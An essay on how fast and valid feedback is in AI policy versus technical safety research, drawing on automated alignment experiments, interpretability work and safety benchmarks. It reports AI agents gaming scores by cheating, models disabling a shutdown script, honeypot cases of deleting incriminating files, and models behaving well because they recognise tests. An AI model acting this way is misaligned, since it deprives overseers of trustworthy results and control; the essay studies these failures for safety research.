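# Feedback and Measurable Progress in AI Policy Work and Technical Safety Research

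## The claim and what a useful feedback loop needs

Efforts to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence fall into two broad kinds. Technical research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. Policy work, also called governance work, deals with the rules and institutions that govern AI, and includes policy research, drafting, advocacy and implementation. People deciding which to work on or fund often compare how soon each shows results, and the comparison usually favours technical research. They argue that technical researchers soon learn whether they are succeeding, while policy workers wait years for results that no one can credit to them.

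Two invented examples roughly illustrate the argument. In the first, a researcher is testing a training method meant to stop a language model from flattering its users. After a month, she has trained a dozen versions of the model, run each through a few thousand test conversations and discarded most of them. Two versions flatter users much less than the original, and she knows by how much. In the second, an advocate wants a bill to include a clause requiring AI developers to report serious accidents. After a month, he has had nine meetings. He knows which legislative staff answer his emails, and one of them has asked him for draft text.

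After two years the researcher has published a method, and a company uses a version of it. She still doesn't know whether a much more capable model, trained the same way, would be honest when it had something to gain from lying. The advocate's bill has passed with a weaker form of his clause. He can't tell whether the clause would have been included without him, since four other groups asked for something similar. The first accident reports are not due for another year. The researcher is clearly ahead at one month, but her lead is harder to judge at two years because each of them still lacks the knowledge that matters most.

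The researcher's routine is only part of technical research. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places the field on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers work on existing models. They write code, build and run tests, study a model's internal workings, or look for ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing harm. Theoretical researchers reason about future systems, and many of them mostly prove theorems. A theorist may go a year without a result, so the claim of fast feedback applies to the empirical end.

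Policy work is at least as mixed. Research organisations and advocacy groups develop and promote proposals, but someone in government has to turn them into bills or enforceable rules. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, that step (getting the details right, drafting language that holds up, dealing with rival agencies) is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas.

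### Three claims in one

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* contains the usual complaint in plain form. Results from policy research take a long time to appear, their usefulness is hard to evaluate even afterwards, and when a government does enact a policy it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made the difference. People tend to draw more from this than a complaint about signals. The larger argument contains three claims:

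- The signal claim: technical research returns faster and clearer signals than policy work.
- The tractability claim: policy work therefore looks less tractable than it is, where tractability means how much progress an extra unit of money or effort buys.
- The measurement claim: better measurement could correct this.

Each can be true without the others. Even if the signal claim holds, policy work may look exactly as tractable as it is, either because funders already allow for slow signals or because progress in policy really is as hard to buy as it looks. And if policy work does look less tractable than it is, slow signals need not be the reason, since funders who came up through research may be more comfortable judging research.

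Read strictly, the measurement claim assumes that there is a mistake to correct. On a looser reading, which doesn't need that assumption, better measurement would give everyone a more accurate picture of policy work, though the picture might be worse than they had supposed. The measurement claim can also fail while the other two hold. If signals are weak because major laws are few and each differs from the last, a scoring system won't fix that, because it can't produce more laws. Measures also tend to stop being good ones once people aim at them, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, an advocacy group funded by the number of meetings it holds will hold more meetings, whether or not they affect policy.

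### What makes a feedback loop useful

In a feedback loop, someone acts, sees a result that depends on the action, and adjusts. Most of the attention goes to delay, the time between the action and the first informative result. Delay varies widely within one job. An advocate hears back from a legislative office in a day or two but learns about the effects of the law after several years.

Long delays can also make feedback out of date by the time it arrives. The capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some current rules, for example, apply to a model according to how much computing power its developer used to train it, but developers can now also gain capability by using more when the model runs. A regulator who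 finds out in year four how well the training threshold worked may be learning about a kind of system that developers no longer build.

Noise is variation in a result that has nothing to do with the action being judged. An election or the retirement of a committee chair can determine whether a clause passes, whatever its merits. More trials reduce the effect of noise, because the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent trials. Suppose a style of advocacy doubles a bill's chance of passing, from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect this large at the conventional 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 200 bills that got the advocacy and 200 similar bills that did not. A researcher whose method doubles the rate at which a model admits ignorance, also from 10% to 20%, needs about 200 questions for each of two models,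 but she can have the answers the same day.

Attribution means working out how much of a result is due to a given person, group or method. A safety researcher can do this for a new training method by comparing the trained model with a copy that didn't receive the training. People working on policy have no second legislature to use for such a comparison. Attribution is still difficult once a law is in force, because regulation changes incentives and flows of information, and companies adapt to it. The resulting effects are often delayed and indirect, according to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025).

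That leaves validity. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe directly, and its validity is how closely it tracks that outcome. More trials do nothing for validity. As a rough picture, with n measurements,

average score = true outcome + gap + noise/√n

where the gap is the systematic difference between the proxy and the outcome. As n grows the noise term shrinks towards zero, and the gap stays the size it was. A researcher with a million test conversations and a poor test gets a very precise wrong answer.

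Policy workers can have the same trouble even when they get a law passed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major legislation on it in 2016 and again in 2018. Anyone who used enacted legislation as the proxy would have recorded two successes, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase.

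These properties concern what can be learned from a result, whereas legibility is how easily an outsider, such as a funder, can see whether work is succeeding. A private memo that changes one minister's mind may produce a lot of progress for very little money and leave no trace that a funder could check. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says about 70% of its work falls in that category and warns funders of a "legibility bias" against it. He runs the kind of organisation that such a bias would hurt, so his warning is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding.

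Technical research has the reverse combination. Well-run experiments can give clear results every week, but those results may show that nothing is working. 80,000 Hours rates technical research "moderately tractable, though we're highly uncertain", and lists as a drawback that good technical ways of reducing the risk may be hard to find.

Still, feedback and tractability are partly linked. People who can see their mistakes correct them, and so achieve more with the next year's funding. One commenter on Segerie's post objected that invisible work draws no criticism, never visibly fails and harms no one's reputation, so nothing improves it when its quality is poor. If the commenter is right, some policy work is less tractable because its feedback is weak, and a funder is right to rate it lower for that reason. That would count against the tractability claim, which depends on the low rating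 being an error.

### When experience turns into skill

Where measurements are thin, people fall back on the judgement of experienced practitioners. The standard account of when such judgement deserves trust comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied experts who decide well under pressure, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for real intuitive skill. The environment must have regularities, so that there are cues to what will happen next. And people must have an adequate chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". (They use "validity" for the first condition, as a property of an environment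 and its cues. Here the word applies to proxies.)

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could spot infants with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, using cues that in some cases were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman's own early work in the Israeli army did not meet them. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt confident about each new case after learning this. One of the paper's firmer conclusions is therefore that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, also describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under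 specifiable conditions.

Policy advocates may still be able to develop skill, even though Kahneman and Klein put long-term forecasts of political events in a "zero-validity" environment. They rely on Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Those forecasts concerned large strategic and economic developments years ahead. Whether a committee will accept an amendment next month is a much smaller question, and an advocate may face dozens like it in a year. People can also develop skill when outcomes are highly uncertain, as good poker players do when they learn to find favourable bets.

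Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise fits better. They think professionals are generally skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and have trouble telling which are which. Kahneman's examples include intelligence analysts and psychotherapists, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The advocate could well become a fine judge of what a committee will accept but remain a poor judge of which laws prevent accidents. The researcher could become very good at improving a test score without any particular insight into whether the score will matter for later models. Success at the short-term task would make either of them more confident about the long-term one.

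Feedback can also mislead, and quick feedback that misleads is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where this happens, along with the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

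The paper is also relevant to the measurement claim. Where cues are weak, simple statistical rules tend to do at least as well as experts, largely because the rules are consistent. In one review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, the rules were clearly more accurate in 63 and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. This gives some support to funders who want to score grants by a written formula. But Kahneman and Klein say such rules should be used only under certain conditions, including a reliable, measurable criterion of success and a body of similar cases, and AI policy is short of both.

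### Two statements about missing feedback

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. In 2025 he argued that AI governance gives funders very limited feedback because its final outcome is far off and there will either be a catastrophe or not. By the time anyone knows, he argued, it may be too late to change the grants. He contrasted this with malaria work, where a funder can look at infection rates among the people a grant served and gradually learn which grants work. When questioned, he wrote in a later comment that he had spoken too loosely. He said governance grants could be assessed, but that doing so took more deliberate effort than assessing most other grants and had less established practice to draw on.

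The softer version is easier to defend, and it allows that the measurement claim may still be partly right. Green-Lowe was also writing about funders, several of whom had turned his organisation down. Funders wait longer for feedback than advocates do, since an advocate can learn within days that a legislative office dislikes his wording, while a funder sees a report at the end of the year.

His reason for the missing feedback also applies to technical research. A catastrophe that happens once or not at all gives someone who funds experiments on language models no more feedback, until it is too late, than it gives someone who funds policy work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute write that alignment research "lacks the safe feedback loops" that let other sciences correct their errors. Alignment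 research is the part of technical research that tries to give AI systems the intended goals. Researchers want to know whether a deployed model takes a harmful action against its developers' intentions, but they cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out, so they work with proxies. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research on making models more capable, where developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat.

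They are concerned with very advanced systems. Researchers can directly observe much of the misbehaviour in today's models, and the signal claim seems to hold for that part of the work. For the catastrophic risks that motivate much of the field, both policy work and technical research depend on proxies. Researchers get proxy results sooner and in far larger numbers than advocates do, but it is still an open question whether those results track the danger any better.

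## How technical research gets quick results

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives an unusually exact timetable for an empirical safety project. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. They followed much the same steps as a human researcher would, within fixed limits on time and computing. One kind was sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with false beliefs that a user states.

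### One cycle, step by step

To start a cycle, the agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a table of what other agents have tried, then picks a hypothesis. For sycophancy, the hypothesis might be that training a model on conversations in which the user is confidently wrong will make it less likely to give in to users. Before any training, the agent writes a short paper covering the data, the settings and the reasons for expecting the idea to work. The paper can't be changed afterwards, so nobody can revise the explanation to fit the result.

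Then comes the experiment. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end graphics chip.

A separate program scores the result. It runs the trained model through three to five benchmarks, which are standard test sets with automatic marking, and sets the scores against a baseline, in this case the same model before training. For each benchmark,

share of gap closed = (new score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

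A model whose benchmark score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combine the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean (the nth root of the n shares multiplied together), which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gets about 0.34, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary average. A method gets zero if it leaves any benchmark no better than before. The researchers also reject a method if the model has clearly become worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

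The agent shares the score with the other agents and starts again with a revised idea. Five agents work on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours and get scores for roughly 150 methods, so each cycle takes one agent at most about 1.6 hours on average.

People are slower. In an earlier experiment on similarly small models, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. They needed nearly two days per method, although each training run took less than two hours. Tuning takes many runs, and between runs somebody has to write code and work out what went wrong. AI has already taken over much of this work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that by the end of 2025 the company's model, Claude, was writing almost all research code, whereas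 people had written most of it by hand at the start of that year.

The cycle is easy to repeat because the models are a small fraction of the size of a leading commercial one and a program does the marking. A failed attempt also doesn't affect the next one, which starts from an untouched copy of the original model, whereas an advocate who annoys a committee chair still has to work with that person afterwards. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

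When an experiment is repeated many times, the best result can be misleading. Scores are noisy, so the best of 150 will be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and they caught some agents exploiting it by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The remedy is to test the top-scoring methods on something they weren't optimised for. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Selected methods also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when an agent optimised for only one benchmark, its result did not carry over.

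### Which part of the field this describes

Every timed step in that account is what Leike calls a crisp task, a term he proposed in 2024. Bowkis and colleagues use it for one end of a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples include proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well.

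Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write a rule for doing so. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement is systematically wrong, because then asking more people doesn't help. Bowkis and colleagues worry about questions such as how much researchers can learn about the next, more capable model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one.

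A single project usually contains both kinds. Chen and colleagues had already decided that sycophancy was worth studying and that the benchmarks captured it, admitting each benchmark only after extensive checks, so the sycophancy agents didn't have to settle either question. The timetable leaves out that preparation and the later judgement about what a better score means for a system that could do serious harm.

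In research on making models more capable, it is also hard to judge an idea in isolation, but as Charlie Griffin points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores. Alignment researchers can't always wait for that kind of evidence, because the decisive test for some of their questions would be dangerous.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how other people can check it. Some work can be checked with experiments or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He calls work that neither can settle "conceptual research". Experimental research takes hard thinking too, but the only way to evaluate a conceptual argument is to think about it more. His standard examples from outside the field are philosophy, futurism and some forms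 of political debate, where he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker than in science.

Carlsmith also separates ordinary science from what he calls "number-go-up" work, which is common in capabilities research and mainly asks whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Most empirical alignment research looks to him more like biology or physics, where researchers have to ask whether a result is interesting and whether the hypothesis fits the data. He thinks science has a good record of answering such questions, though doing so takes longer than reading a score. In formal work, a finished proof can be checked conclusively, but whether its assumptions fit real AI systems may still be a matter of judgement.

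The claim of fast feedback therefore holds only for some empirical work, namely experiments on behaviour that current models already show and that researchers already know how to measure. Within that work, the cycle of an hour or two is found in research aimed at improving a metric. Someone writing about how a superhuman system might deceive its overseers gets no such feedback, and in this respect is closer to a policy analyst than to a colleague who runs experiments.

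### Sparse autoencoders

Even in the faster areas of technical research, a quick measurement can leave the important question unanswered. The clearest example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

While a language model processes text, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break those lists into readable parts. It has a large dictionary of patterns, called features. For each activation it has to select a small number of features that, added together in the right amounts, rebuild the original list. In a simple version, training minimises

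reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

where the first term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to something a person could recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice. If that worked for any activation, much else in interpretability would become far easier.

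Researchers could easily score an autoencoder by counting how many features it used, then putting its rebuilt activations back into the language model and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. They could use these scores to tell whether each new design was better than the last. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this research and found designs that improved the scores.

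In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now think the team made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster with different measures. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but it was unrealistic. Nobody knew how useful a smaller, nonzero error was, or how small the error had to be before the features became useful. In the six months after the 2023 Anthropic paper that popularized the method, the team learned little about whether the method would produce the readable account they wanted.

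They learned far more from practical tests. They reasoned that if the features were meaningful, a classifier built from a few of them should work better than an ordinary classifier on text unlike its training examples. It mostly didn't. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In later work to suppress models' awareness of being tested, autoencoders did no better than steering, a simpler technique that pushes activations in a chosen direction.

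The method did help researchers find features that mark whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are powerful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that researchers who do know are usually better off building a dataset to study it directly. The team cut back its work on the method, a decision its members doubt they could have made with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

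The team's feedback had been fast and had little noise from the start, but the team lacked evidence that the feedback was valid. It got that evidence only by making predictions that could turn out false.

Reconstruction can still be a useful training target. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They judge the tool by other measures. On separate tests, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. AI agents with the tool also did better than the comparison agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

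### Choosing a proxy task, and the case against it

Nanda and colleagues now ask researchers to begin with a "North Star", a problem that matters for advanced AI going well, and then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives objective feedback on progress towards it. A proxy passes their test if success on it would make researchers believe they had got closer to the North Star. Reducing reconstruction error fails this test. Finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model passes if the North Star is detecting models that secretly pursue their own goals. Even a good proxy can stop measuring progress on the real problem when researchers optimize for it, so Nanda and colleagues advise them to keep looking for ways this might happen.

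Their own work on shutdown shows how short the cycle can be. In the experiment, a model solves maths problems on a computer after learning that it will be shut down before it finishes. The model can disable the shutdown script, and some models did, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. Tools that inspect a model's internals take a lot of resources to apply to leading models, so the team looked for the reason in the simplest way available, by reading the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It suggested that the model was confused between the instructions to finish the maths and to accept shutdown. The team then changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time. They stopped there because the simplest method had given them an answer.

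The team says researchers can also start from curiosity, provided they set a time limit and eventually show that their insight helps with a proxy task. Internally, the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and it allows one extension, also with a time limit. It acknowledges that some work, such as research on new model architectures, has inherently longer feedback loops and needs longer limits.

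Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in a comment on the post by Nanda and colleagues that important scientific contributions often come from "open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths", and that reasoning about impact steers people away from them. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, while considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. He also thought that much of AI safety had settled for modest improvements and no longer aspired to the kind of understanding that could solve the problem. He later clarified that this wider complaint was mainly about other parts of the field, which he considers less relevant to solving alignment than the DeepMind team's work.

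Some of those who replied rejected the premise. One wrote that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people don't believe safety depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. Another expected no method to "solve" alignment but thought modest approaches could still reduce the risk a great deal, while the search for a new paradigm might achieve more or might waste a lot of time. Another reply argued that curiosity about deep questions had driven much of AI's progress and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that AI researchers had originally been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning took off when the field put this aside to pursue "more legible metrics". He admitted that it is easy to make a theory like his fit the past.

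Nanda and colleagues anticipated the objection that undirected research may produce the most important insights. They accept this and want part of the field to do such research. Their argument is about what an additional researcher should work on. Many researchers find curiosity-driven work most appealing, so Nanda and colleagues expect it to attract more people than its value justifies.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, because people remember them because they succeeded and have mostly forgotten the equally curious people who found nothing. But he is right that a team that drops every direction without promising signs after a few weeks won't find out which ones needed two years, and a proxy task can't correct this. The team's record of quick results will still look excellent. Technical feedback is therefore fast partly because of the problems researchers choose.

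Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction, although Nanda and colleagues reported in 2025 that its head, Jack Lindsey, was wary of focusing too much on objective proxy tasks. He found them useful as a final check but not especially helpful during research. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more weight on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also taken up basic research that describes models' cognition at different levels of abstraction.

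Most of the reasons Lindsey gives are about why the work is needed. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more. He points to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why. These needs don't show that the older programme would have failed with more time, but they do give the team more immediate targets. When a monitor misses a known case of misbehaviour, the failure is clearer than when a reconstruction score gets slightly worse.

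### Why automation favours work that can be checked

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows what happens when the checking is fully automatic. They wanted to make progress on a problem that people will face if AI systems become smarter than their supervisors. As a stand-in, they had a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak teacher makes mistakes, and the research problem is to get the strong student to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The measure is

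performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

where the best score is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this in parallel. Each started with a rough direction and could use a shared forum and a server that scored its predictions. In five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, they reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat responses, for about $18,000. The two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The comparison was uneven, because the humans were tuning four known methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit as often as they liked, but it shows that money can buy a lot of experimentation once a score exists.

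Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best method made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the improvement was within the noise.

Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, so the teacher no longer mattered. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The team disqualified the cheats it found, but had not predicted any of them. Chen and colleagues, who used stricter controls and several benchmarks at once, detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those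 runs.

Their later study also makes the failure at full scale look less permanent. They had an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model came close to the released model's alignment scores with only about 2,400 training examples. Those scores cover the same ten kinds of misbehaviour and provide little evidence about any others.

Checkable work is easier to automate because an agent with a reliable score can run all night without supervision. Without such a score, a person has to read the agent's output and judge whether it is any good, which is harder than it sounds. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their output look useful than at making it useful, especially where checking is hard. Bowkis and colleagues give one reason to expect this. Training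 on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem with a single objective measure and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

Automation first speeds up the part of technical research that was already fast, but it might also help the slower parts in two ways. Carlsmith hopes that automated experimenters will do a lot of work on ways to evaluate research that nobody can test directly. Wen and colleagues expect automation to reduce the time researchers spend on well-specified problems, leaving them more time for vaguer and riskier ones. They think the bottleneck is now moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. People designed the evaluations in both experiments.

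## Where technical measures stop tracking safety

AI agents can now improve a score overnight, so it matters a great deal whether a better score means a safer model. The score may have improved only because the model is more capable, detected that it was being tested, or was trained on something very similar to the test.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Larger models with more training data do better on almost every test, including many that people call safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely the two go together. They started with 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school maths and medicine, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. The scores went into a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and the researchers rescaled the columns so that each had the same average and spread. A standard technique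 called principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁ × (benchmark 1) + w₂ × (benchmark 2) + … + w₁₂ × (benchmark 12)

This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A tiny Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

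Next they ranked the models by capability and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders match exactly, around zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They then repeated the calculation, ranking the models by the amount of computing used to train them instead of by capability.

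To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests that are meant to overlap. The maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They argue that a safety benchmark that correlates this closely with capability isn't measuring anything very distinct from it. They treat correlations under 40% as low.

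Two of the benchmarks they examined are common tests of whether a model answers in the way people want. In MT-Bench, a language model grades the answers to 80 questions. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with training compute. Chatbot Arena scores had correlations of 62.1% and 61.5%, respectively.

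The case against MT-Bench is stronger. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 62% for MT-Bench but only 39% for Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's unsquared correlation of 62% also has a wide margin of error, from roughly 30% to 80%, because it is based on only 26 models. The models ranged from very small to large, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would among leading models alone. Since people tend to prefer competent answers, tests of preference can be expected to reward competence. Both tests were unlikely to catch a capable model lying to its developers.

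Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really cause fewer accidents. But its score is a poor guide to whether a safety team has achieved anything, because the developer could have got much the same rise by training a larger model. The before-and-after comparisons that Chen and colleagues used largely avoid this problem, because they start from the same model each time. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a benchmark is useful, since random scores would have one too.

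It is also hard to guess which safety benchmarks correlate with capability. One can argue that alignment is separate from capability because it concerns how readily people can direct a system, whatever the system can do, but one can equally argue that training a model to please people will make it smarter because people prefer smarter models. Ren and colleagues want designers of safety benchmarks to measure and report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

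Capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Their review of 210 safety benchmarks deals mainly with what the scores leave out. Of these benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, such as bias or familiar tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that people anticipate but don't yet understand well. Yu and colleagues found only two that could reveal behaviour nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 come with an explicit account of the risks they don't cover.

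For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass. Such a figure treats a rude answer and a lethal one alike, and it ignores how often each kind of request comes up in practice. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction for how often requests occur:

expected frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

On one benchmark, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. These rates look similar, but requests for hateful or toxic content were nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The expected number of harmful answers in each category is its share of all requests multiplied by the rate at which the model fails to refuse them. Per million requests of all kinds, that gives about 11 harmful answers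 on self-harm and about 69 hateful or toxic answers, a sixfold difference. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which is an open question.

### A model that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

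Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model the company released in 2025, describes 100 honeypot scenarios. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing its confidential techniques to students. The model learns from company emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

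Zero failures in 100 trials rules out a failure rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to situations where the model behaves as it does in the tests, and a model that recognizes tests may behave differently in real use.

To find out how much the recognition mattered, Anthropic's researchers intervened on the model's activations. They took pairs of short texts that differed only in whether they described the assistant as an AI being tested in a simulated conversation or as an AI talking with a user. The difference between the activations for the two texts gives a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". The researchers then pushed the activations in the opposite direction while they ran the model on the honeypots. They did the same with features from a sparse autoencoder, including one for fake or suspicious content.

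Every direction the researchers tried made the model mention testing less often. Misbehaviour, which had been at zero, stayed there or rose to between 1% and 5% with most directions, and reached 8–9% at most. In the compliance-scan scenario, the model had originally refused to delete anything, but after one of these interventions it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Pushing the model along ten random features with the same force produced no misbehaviour, so the effect didn't come from just any disturbance.

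The 8–9% figure is the highest of several noisy results, so chance probably inflated it, and it is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate. The interventions may also have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic mentions that they might have weakened the model's reasoning, or that some of the directions might partly represent ethical behaviour, though it considers the second explanation less likely.

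Results on other scenarios were mixed. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved. The interventions raised misbehaviour to a few percent (one or a few cases), compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and misbehaviour stayed at zero under every intervention. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was more sensitive to the interventions and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that the finished model behaves well partly because it recognises tests and partly because of improvements that don't depend on recognising them. It adds that this could happen without deliberate deceit, since noticing a test might remind the model of its principles.

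Even on this fairly reassuring reading, honeypots are considerably less reliable as evidence of safety. Without the interventions, nobody could have said how much of the improvement from 11% to zero was real. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to report full results for three families of extreme scenarios, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explains in the system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so the company didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

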